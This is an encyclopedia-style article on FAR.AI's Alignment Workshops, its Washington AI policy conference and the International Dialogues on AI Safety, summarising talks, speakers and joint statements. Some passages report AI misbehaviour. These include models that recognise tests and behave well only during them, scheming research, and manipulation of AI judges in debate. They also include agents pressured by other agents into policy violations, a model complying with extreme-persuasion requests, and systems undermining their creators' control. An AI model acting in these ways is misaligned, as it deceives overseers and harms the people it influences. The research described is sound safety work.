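# FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops and its other events: the AI policy conference, the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the specialized workshops

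## FAR.AI and the Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI safety and runs meetings for people who work on it. Its best-known series, the Alignment Workshop, brings machine-learning researchers together to discuss AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. FAR.AI also runs a policy conference in Washington, workshops on single subjects and a weekly seminar. It co-organised the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere agree on joint statements. Most of the public record of these events consists of FAR.AI's own event pages, write-ups and recordings, so the attendance figures and summaries of talks come from FAR.AI.

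### The organisation and its operating model

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022. Gleave is chief executive, and Berzins was first chief operating officer and is now president. In *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023), a review of its first year and a half, FAR.AI described itself as "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator". It had 12 full-time staff and three lines of work: research, a shared office in Berkeley called FAR.Labs, and "field building", which meant workshops to draw more researchers into AI safety. By late 2026 it called itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit", and its stated goal was to get safety techniques from research papers into deployed systems.

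The operating model behind the newer description has four stages. First, FAR.AI's researchers look for new solutions to technical problems. In the second stage, field building, FAR.AI uses meetings and grants to interest more researchers in those ideas. It then prototypes the best ideas from that wider field at close to the scale of the leading commercial models. The last stage, adoption, covers testing models before their release, advising the companies that build them, training government staff and "convening decision makers". FAR.AI also publishes safety rankings of models and advises governments to give developers a reason to invest in safety.

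Two of the four stages thus include meetings, but FAR.AI does not say which event serves which stage. The Alignment Workshop appears to belong mainly to field building, and the Washington policy conference mainly to adoption. In its 2023 review, which supports the first inference, FAR.AI listed its New Orleans workshop under field building and wrote that its workshops were chiefly for machine-learning researchers, who could learn about AI safety and find collaborators. The programmes of later workshops, notably London's, fit that label less well.

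FAR.AI lists three event formats on its *Events* page: the Alignment Workshop, the weekly FAR.AI Seminar in Berkeley, and "Specialized Workshops", a broad label for meetings on a particular problem in safety, security or governance.

### Eight editions

FAR.AI counts eight Alignment Workshops so far. The dates below come from its list of *Past Events*, and most of the attendance figures come from its reports on individual workshops.

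| Edition | Date | Host conference | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | none | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | none | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | none | over 200 |
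| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | nearly 200 |

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first workshop, in San Francisco, according to *alignment workshop talks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The post does not list FAR.AI as an organiser. FAR.AI's attendance figures also suggest that it did not host that workshop. In its 2023 review, it reported two workshops that year with about 150 participants in total, too few to include both the 80 people in San Francisco and the roughly 140 it reported at the time for New Orleans. FAR.AI therefore seems to have begun hosting the series in New Orleans, although it now lists San Francisco as the inaugural edition.

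NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main annual conferences in machine learning, and five of the eight editions took place next to one of them. This saves researchers a separate trip and lets FAR.AI draw on a larger crowd for informal gatherings. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 149 participants at the New Orleans workshop and more than 500 guests at its evening social. FAR.AI reports in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) that around 250 researchers came to an open social after the Vienna workshop, and nearly 100 stayed for an "unconference" the next day, an informal programme with 18 short talks and five discussion sessions. The series can also attract many people without one of the three conferences nearby, as it did in London, which drew more people than any edition except San Diego.

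Seoul is the latest Alignment Workshop that FAR.AI has held. FAR.AI announced a Bay Area workshop for "Winter 2026" in its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* at the start of 2026, but its record of past events lists no Alignment Workshop after Seoul.

### How an edition works

Since Vienna, the programme committees that FAR.AI names have had two to five members, most of them from outside the organisation. The five members of the San Diego committee, listed in *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, were Gleave, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. FAR.AI's event page for Seoul, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, lists only two members, Kimin Lee of the Korean university KAIST and Xudong Pan of Fudan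 University in Shanghai. Committee members often speak at the workshops as well. Some of the praise on FAR.AI's website is not fully independent, because it comes from committee members. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who sat on the Bay Area committee, calls the workshop "my go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who sat on the Vienna committee, says no academic event he has attended was more productive for the time it took.

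The programme consists mostly of talks. A few keynotes open the day, longer talks follow in thematic sessions, and lightning talks of about five minutes let many more people present. According to FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), the Singapore workshop had over 40 presentations in one day, twenty of them lightning talks, as well as office hours. Between talks, participants have small-group breakout discussions and one-to-one meetings.

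Under FAR.AI's rules for London and Seoul, everything said at the venue or on the event's messaging platform is off the record unless a participant explicitly agrees to a conversation being reported or a speaker in the main hall chooses to go on the record. Journalists may attend but must wear a press badge, and only registered press and the organisers may write about the event for news outlets.

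FAR.AI posts talks on its YouTube channel when the speakers agree to release them. It lists 32 sessions for San Diego, the same talks it describes in its report, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The list does not include the conversation with former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, the panel of leading funders of alignment research, or the closing session with staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore follow the research presented in San Diego much more easily than the discussions about funding and company practice.

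FAR.AI reports no joint statement from any Alignment Workshop. After the Seoul workshop, it wrote that there was "no single conclusion at the end of the day" and gave its own view in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that AI safety needs measurements that people can trust and standards that someone can enforce. Several speakers made similar arguments. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton, for example, reported that the accuracy of AI agents on his benchmarks had risen steadily over recent generations of models while their reliability had barely changed. But the summary is also close to what Gleave said on the opening panel, where he asked for a technical standard that would assure a system's safety with better than 99% confidence. Nobody asked the nearly 200 participants to sign the summary, and it is best read as the host's view of the day.

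### London, March 2026

FAR.AI's report *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes three opening and keynote talks, twelve main talks and nineteen lightning talks over two days.

Gleave opened by arguing, as he would again in Seoul, that the lack of a shared definition of a safe system holds back coordination on AI safety. Without one, he said, companies and governments cannot hold one another to account. He cited civil and nuclear engineering as models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind addressed theorists, many of whose proposals he considers far removed from how developers train and deploy models. He thinks theory helps most when it makes testable predictions and accounts for computing costs. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed independent verification organisations, which would check whether AI systems meet safety standards and vouch for them to regulators and the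 public. She argued that many of the legal and economic mechanisms for this already exist in liability law, insurance markets and government purchasing.

Many of the technical talks were about whether safety tests can be trusted. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon suggested building evaluations that a model cannot distinguish from real use, so that it has no basis for behaving differently. He drew on the game theory concept of "imperfect recall", in which a player cannot tell which of several situations it is in. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, wanted researchers to work out which training conditions produce scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, so that they could predict it before a model's release. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and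 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, doubted the methods of research on scheming. He compared it with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and warned that circular reasoning may mislead scheming researchers too.

Speakers also disagreed in the lightning talks, for example about "debate", a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model in training to manipulate an AI judge. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit the judge's systematic biases. Both results can hold because much depends on the judge, but a researcher deciding whether to build on debate would want to know both.

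Four of the twelve main talks were about law and policy. Two of the speakers came from the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Matthieu Delescluse explained how the Act's Code of Practice creates enforceable requirements for the developers of the most advanced models. His colleague Simon Möller described how the Code is being put into practice and where safety researchers could strengthen it. Robert Trager of Oxford presented a framework for international governance with "red lines", and Stephen Casper of MIT showed how machine-learning researchers can shape policy by giving vague legal terms a measurable meaning. In a lightning talk, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed researchers to the EU bodies through which they can advise regulators.

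Researchers thus heard from officials who write and apply the rules and who wanted technical help with them. This is close to what FAR.AI calls "convening decision makers", so the inference that the Alignment Workshop serves field building and other events serve adoption is only roughly right.

Other workshops, like London, also covered law and government. Judging by their titles, none of the 26 talks in San Francisco in 2023 did, but New Orleans already had a governance session, in which Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems. FAR.AI reports in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) that speakers in Santa Cruz covered AI policy in Washington, Britain, the EU and China, and that an evening session discussed the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In Seoul, Casper sat on a panel with staff of the EU AI Office and of the British and Korean AI safety institutes,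 though the EU official spoke in a personal capacity.

The London report is probably incomplete. FAR.AI also lists Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI as speakers on the event page, *London Alignment Workshop*, but describes no talk by either. FAR.AI gives no reason, though the two may have chosen to stay off the record.

### Admission and money

All FAR.AI events are by invitation, and people who want an invitation fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*. FAR.AI asks for their position, field and institution, a summary of past work, the questions they hope to make progress on, and whether they already do AI safety research. It "highly" prefers a link to a Google Scholar profile, which suggests that a publication record counts. It also tells applicants not to expect a reply. FAR.AI mentions no fee on the form, but attendance may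 still not be free.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the process from the perspective of a newcomer who attended the London edition after moving into AI safety from physics and industry through a fellowship in Cambridge. It estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, about four people. That is a tiny sample from an already selective programme, so the overall acceptance rate could be quite different.

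This participant valued the meetings more than the talks. The organisers urged everyone to use an app that listed all attendees and let them book one-to-one conversations, and invitations began to arrive before the workshop opened. The participant had three or four of these conversations a day, as well as unplanned ones over coffee and meals. The talks, many of them around ten minutes long, gave a quick survey of the field, and a discussion group on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) went into more depth.

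The author's project was on "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, and how to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed in the model's answers. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then went through the project as if reviewing a paper. Someone else suggested a possible collaboration, though whether it came about is unknown. This is one satisfied guest's account, written within weeks of the event, but it gives an example of what FAR.AI said in 2023 the workshops were for.

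The clearest public funding figure is for the two-day workshop held in New Orleans before NeurIPS 2023. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, records that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for it. That is about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, though the event may have had other funding. At the start of 2026, FAR.AI told its newsletter readers that it was looking for more funders from outside the traditional AI safety world.

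## The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference

FAR.AI's policy conference, Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP), brings engineers and researchers to Washington to meet the people who write and apply rules for AI. It covers technical AI governance, meaning technical work, such as chip security, model testing or verification, that helps people make and enforce those rules. FAR.AI has held it twice, both times with the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank; and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

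### Two editions

The first edition took place on 31 May and 1 June 2025. FAR.AI reported more than 150 participants in its press release, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). The event page, also titled *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025), invited researchers and engineers, "especially in hardware", as well as policymakers who wanted to learn more. FAR.AI hoped to inspire technical professionals, build networks among them and prompt new work on open problems in governance. The conference was thus partly a recruiting effort, much like the Alignment Workshop but for a different field.

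Some of the talks gave newcomers an overview. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained that reports on AI progress contradict one another because experts disagree on whether current methods will keep producing breakthroughs, how far AI can improve AI, and whether it will remain a tool that people control. Ben Bucknall of Oxford showed how to break a governance problem, such as regulators' lack of information, into technical questions that researchers could work on. Other speakers aimed to persuade. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that the United States might have only three years to prepare for artificial general intelligence, and called for export controls, faster development at home and diplomacy with China.

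FAR.AI paid for the 2025 conference from its general funds and from gifts by two donors, Nevin Freeman and Brandon Goldman. FAR.AI does not give the amounts, and its general funds can include money from any of its supporters, so it is unclear who paid for most of the conference.

The second edition, on 30 and 31 March 2026, drew over 200 people. FAR.AI's event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026), names no donors and puts more emphasis on "strong, direct relationships between policymakers and leading technical experts". The programme also dealt more with current disputes in Congress and the states, with sessions on whether federal law should override state AI laws and on the risks of chatbots for children. Speakers came from the chip company Nvidia, Anthropic and the State Department, none of which had anyone on the 2025 speaker list.

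### Gleave's case for better tools

In *Day 1 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) opened the first conference by objecting to the common view that governments must choose between rapid innovation and safety through expensive regulation. Gleave argued that the choice looks so stark because policymakers lack the technical means to make more precise rules.

Gleave's main precedent was air pollution. Banning coal plants would have seriously damaged the economy, while inaction harmed public health. Once engineers had standard ways to measure emissions, regulators could set a cap for each power plant and let plants trade permits. An operator could then choose to fit filters, run the plant only at peak demand or buy permits from another company. His other example was differential privacy, a mathematical method that lets organisations such as the US Census Bureau publish statistics about a population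 while protecting the individuals in the data.

Gleave then named two gaps in AI policy that he thought engineers could close. The first was in testing AI models for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of the expertise on these weapons is classified and held in national laboratories, where staff often cannot test the leading models because they would have to send secret material over the public internet. Gleave proposed that a trusted third party run the models in a secure facility, which would protect both the test questions and the developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second gap was in export controls on AI chips. Gleave cited a CNAS estimate that smugglers had brought more than 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, worth around $2.5 billion, into China within a year. He said that the controls run on "paperwork and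 trust" and that chips able to report their location would give officials a way to check where they are.

These precedents support a narrower claim than the one Gleave opened with. Measurement made a cap on emissions enforceable, but politicians still had to decide how low to set it and who would pay. An agency that uses differential privacy still has to choose how much accuracy to give up. Better tools can reduce the sacrifices a compromise requires and make it easier to enforce, but people will still disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. Gleave himself said it would be too optimistic to expect a clean technical solution to every problem.

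### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, spoke at both editions. In his talk at the first, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he explained how a chip could prove where it is.

A trusted device at a known location in or near the data centre sends the chip a cryptographic challenge. The chip signs it with a secret number built into its hardware and sends it back. If the answer arrives within 10 microseconds, the chip must be less than a mile away, because light travels only about three kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can't make the chip look closer by slowing the connection, since a delay makes it look further away.

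Foster expected manufacturers to object to the cost, so he suggested that a locked-down iPhone could serve as the trusted device, because satellites can locate it and its software is very hard to tamper with. The phone would connect to the data centre's network and check that each chip was present, one at a time. At 10 microseconds per chip, checking 100,000 chips would take about a second. The scheme still depends on hardware secure enough that nobody can copy a chip's secret number into another device or feed the phone a false location.

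A location check can reveal a theft but cannot prevent it. Foster described a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty a week or two later. He therefore also wants chips to require licences that expire. Operators would have to renew them about every six months, and a chip without a valid licence would not start. Six democracies could each hold part of the key for issuing licences, and any four could issue them together, so that no single government had control. Foster acknowledged that this goes well beyond preventing smuggling. Governments would have to agree on conditions for running powerful chips, and he hoped this would give international AI safety conferences something concrete to decide.

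Foster had just helped to introduce the Chip Security Act, which asked only for a study of such licences. He told the 2025 audience that the bill would require manufacturers to build in the circuitry for location checks, but its location requirement has since become looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March 2026, which makes such checks one of about four options. Periodic on-site audits would also qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Foster's story about Singapore suggests that chips can also leave after a successful audit.

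Industry and Foster disagree about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

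The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

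None of this shows that TIAP influenced the bill. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports that the bill was introduced in May 2025, with Foster among the original cosponsors, and that the committee voted 42–0 to advance it on 26 March 2026. Foster therefore supported the bill before the first conference, and the committee voted four days before the second one opened. He may have received useful technical advice at either event, but neither he nor FAR.AI has described any.

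### The RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, also presented his bill, the RAISE Act, at the 2025 conference. It set safety rules for the developers of the most advanced models. According to FAR.AI's recap, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), he argued for acting at state level because AI changes quickly and state legislatures can move faster than Congress.

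New York has since enacted the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must publish reports on the models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The public will not be able to request the incident reports because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

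This bill also existed before its author spoke at TIAP. In the 2025 press release, FAR.AI presented it as a proposal that speakers discussed and did not claim to have helped advance it.

### Tests, versions and standards

Several speakers at the 2026 conference asked whether regulators could rely on the tools they already had, which FAR.AI's recap, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), describes as a common theme.

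Anka Reuel of Stanford looked at tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. She said that any test officials use to justify a decision must measure what the decision depends on and produce a result that isn't mostly noise. OpenAI had used its HealthBench test to support a claim that GPT-5 can help people make healthcare decisions. Reuel found that this use failed the first requirement, because nobody had matched the test questions to recognised medical conditions or shown that higher scores lead to better outcomes for patients.

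Her example for the second was an agent that screens people for welfare benefits, with a reported accuracy of 90%. With uncertainty included, its real accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. FAR.AI does not explain how she calculated this range. If it reflected only chance in the choice of test cases, the standard formula would imply a test of roughly ten cases, though she may have included other sources of error. An agency that required 85% accuracy could not tell from this result whether the agent met the requirement. The average also does not show whether an agent turns away people who qualify or approves people who do not. Two agents that both score 90% might differ in this way, and an agency would have good reason to treat them differently.

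Bucknall, back for a second year, asked how users can know which version of a model has answered them. A company may switch between versions, run a cheaper, compressed one at busy times, or update the model without notice, and users have no reliable way to tell. He compared this with the early internet, where a sender could fake the address a message came from. The problem affects most forms of oversight. An outside evaluator cannot vouch for a model if the company may be serving a different one, and an investigator cannot reconstruct an incident without knowing which version caused it.

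Bucknall's possible remedies range from disclosure by the company to cryptographic proof from secure hardware. Disclosure is much easier to introduce, but the user has to believe the company. The hardware proof relies on the same kind of component as Foster's location check, a "root of trust" that holds a secret key used to authenticate the device. Dominic Rizzo of the security company zeroRISC told the conference that open-source versions of this component already work at scale in Chromebooks and data centres. To encourage chip makers to adopt it, he proposed shielding those that follow recognised best practice from some legal liability. His company works on this technology, so he has a commercial interest in its adoption.

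Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab discussed who writes the detailed requirements for the EU's AI Act, which relies on formal technical standards and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. European standards bodies began work on the standards in 2021, but missed a deadline in April 2025 and a revised one in August. When Chin spoke, there were proposals to delay the obligations that depend on the standards until late 2027. Expert chairs began leading work on the code in September 2024. EU authorities confirmed it as adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the rules it supports took effect.

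Chin explained that a standards process has to trade off consensus, strength of enforcement, detail and speed, and that formal bodies tend to give up speed. Participants may also have reasons to prefer a lax standard or a slow process. The comparison is not quite fair to the standards bodies, though, because their standards mainly concern "high-risk" uses of AI in many industries, while the Code addresses a small number of companies that develop general-purpose models. The smaller task may explain part of the difference in speed.

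### What participants and journalists may repeat

FAR.AI published different rules for participants and journalists at the 2025 conference. Participants followed the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it, where that person worked or who else was there. They could set the rule aside for a conversation if everyone in it explicitly agreed.

For journalists, everything at the venue and on the event's online platforms was off the record, with two exceptions. In the plenary room, speakers could choose to go on the record, and the organisers told the audience whether they had. In a separate press room, conversations were on the record unless a participant asked otherwise. A participant talking to a journalist in the corridor had to move to the press room to give a quote. These rules were stricter than those at the London and Seoul Alignment Workshops,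 where journalists can report a conversation if the participant agrees.

By default, speakers' names were public and other attendees' names were private, and nobody could share the attendee list. Participants and journalists could take photographs or record only in on-the-record sessions or with the consent of everyone involved. FAR.AI could remove people who broke the rules or restrict their access to later events. It kept the Chatham House Rule and the off-the-record default for journalists in 2026.

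Such terms make it easier for people to disagree with their employer's public position. A congressional aide can admit that a bill has a flaw, and an engineer at a chip company can say that a measure its lobbyists oppose would work. Privacy can bring out information, but it also makes that information harder to verify. Foster, for example, says he learned something in private talks with Nvidia that the company would not confirm in public, and nobody else can check whether he understood it correctly. Nothing suggests that those talks took place at TIAP.

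Public sources don't show how many of the 200 participants in the 2026 conference were policymakers, whether these included the staff who draft bills, or whether anyone stayed in touch afterwards. The speaker list is therefore the only public evidence for FAR.AI's statement that the event built direct relationships.

The talks are easier to follow, though coverage is uneven. FAR.AI lists 27 sessions from 2025, but none by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, whom it had named as a keynote speaker. Its 2026 recap covers nine sessions, none featuring the speakers from Nvidia, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the State Department. FAR.AI gives no reason for these omissions. The recaps also contain small errors. The 2025 recap puts the conference in April and calls Bores a state senator, and the 2026 recap describes the unanimous committee vote on the Chip Security Act as "near-unanimous".

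### The same speakers in London and Washington

The second TIAP took place four weeks after the London Alignment Workshop. At least three people spoke at both: Stephen Casper of MIT, Patricia Paskov of RAND and Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI. All three gave different talks at the two events.

In Washington, Casper spoke about sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, which he called the first real test of AI safety across the whole industry. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with careful safeguards. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model without content filters, followed four months later, and within two days it was the main tool for making these deepfakes. Casper concluded that one developer's safeguards do not protect people if another releases a similar model without them, so policymakers have to consider how models spread.

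Paskov's talks had even less in common. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, she reported in London that AI models from late 2025 can reliably design DNA sequences for laboratory synthesis, which lowers the expertise a person would need to misuse biology. Her Washington talk was about AI agents that interact with one another. She argued that existing rules and company frameworks assess models one at a time, although systems that are safe on their own can cause harm together. In her preliminary tests, an agent approved 5% of requests that violated its policy. The share rose to 11% when she gave another agent a simple prompt to use coercion, and to 14% when she prompted it to persuade.

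Pelrine stayed closest to a single subject, AI's power to persuade. In London he argued that AI persuasion does not automatically favour the truth, and that whether it does depends on how developers design their models. In Washington he reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of his team's requests for extreme persuasion, including one to convince a simulated user to join ISIS. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never complied. Since companies evidently know how to prevent this, Pelrine asked why nobody had caught the problem before Gemini 3 Pro's release.

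Casper and Pelrine thus described more concrete harms to the Washington audience than they had to researchers in London, but Paskov did not. The finding on DNA design that she presented in London would have suited TIAP well, since biological risk was on its programme. Time may also have mattered, because Paskov and Pelrine gave lightning talks in London and had longer slots in Washington.

Gleave's opening talks, given nine months apart, also differ. In Washington in 2025, he told policymakers that they lacked the technical mechanisms for good AI policy. In London in 2026, he told researchers that they already had workable tools for making AI systems safer and were largely failing to use them. The claims are compatible because the first was about ways to enforce rules and the second was about safeguards for the models themselves.

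## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Safe AI Forum

FAR.AI also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Unlike participants in the Alignment Workshops, those in the dialogues agree on and sign a statement about extreme risks from AI. The dialogues are a form of "track II" diplomacy, in which people from rival countries meet without representing their governments. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), an independent non-profit that began as a project inside FAR.AI, organises them.

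| Dialogue | Date | Organiser and partners | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and shutdown procedures |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF (within FAR.AI), Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF (within FAR.AI), Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance and verification research |
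| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Four scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI writes in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that it "organized and facilitated" the meeting. Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which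 Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions between people with opposing views.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the event and then co-founded SAIF. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta.

The participants published their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists 19 signatories, including Gleave and Heide. The signatories wanted governments to require the registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models. Independent auditors would check the developers' security and the safety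 of their models. Governments would also define "red lines", and any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They did not specify the red lines, which became the subject of the next meeting.

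### Beijing and Venice

SAIF hosted the second dialogue in March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

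Chinese companies were well represented, but American companies were not. The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice, is the only signatory of the first three statements whom the website identifies as an employee of a leading American developer.

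The Venice dialogue in September 2024 was about enforcing the red lines. FAR.AI describes three proposals in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Under international emergency agreements, national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. Before release, developers whose models exceeded set thresholds would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They would then monitor the model in use and submit to independent audits. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into how states could check safety claims made by developers and other states.

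The full text, which the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, goes further on enforcement. It suggests that an international body could set standards and that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. To apply this penalty, states would need to know who is complying, and the signatories were still asking for research on how to find out, which makes the third proposal a condition for much of the rest.

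### How the participants write and present a statement

In Beijing and Venice, the scientists agreed on their text before officials or other outside guests joined them. They spent the first day in Beijing on technical and policy discussions, which produced the statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them or say what they liked.

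The opening discussions in Venice covered early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Policymakers then joined the scientists, received the statement and discussed how to put it into practice. FAR.AI says these policymakers included former heads of state, and the IDAIS website lists one, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

This order lets scientists propose measures that no government has approved, and lets officials welcome a proposal without committing themselves to it. But the authors and the audience overlap. Robinson is listed as a signatory of the Venice statement, as is Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Singapore government's media and technology regulator. Four staff members of SAIF, which organised the discussion, also signed. It is not clear from the published accounts who writes the first draft or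 what happens when participants disagree.

### From FAR.AI project to independent organisation

SAIF became a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI in 2023. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established non-profit provides a new project with legal status and administration until the project has its own. FAR.AI also advised SAIF on strategy and helped it build up its staff and skills.

FAR.AI announced the separation on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. It wrote that both sides had always intended the sponsorship to be temporary. After SAIF obtained 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status for charities, the two teams had moved its activities to the new organisation. FAR.AI said that independence would let SAIF expand into new initiatives. Besides the dialogues, SAIF does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops.

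Another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024 instead. FAR.AI's biographies of the founders, *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*, give 2025. A Singapore government conference page, SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), still described SAIF as fiscally sponsored by FAR.AI on 26 April 2025, although the organisers may have used an old biography. The most likely explanation is that SAIF gained its own legal status in late 2024 and finished taking over its operations the following spring.

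The one remaining formal tie is Gleave's seat on SAIF's board, which he took to provide continuity and strategic guidance. He serves in a personal capacity, though he is still FAR.AI's chief executive. The two teams say they remain in close contact.

### Shanghai and London

The first dialogue after the separation took place in Shanghai in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference, China's most prominent annual AI gathering. The participants signed a statement on deception by AI systems, writing that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for mandatory safety testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. As in Beijing, the scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology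 executives.

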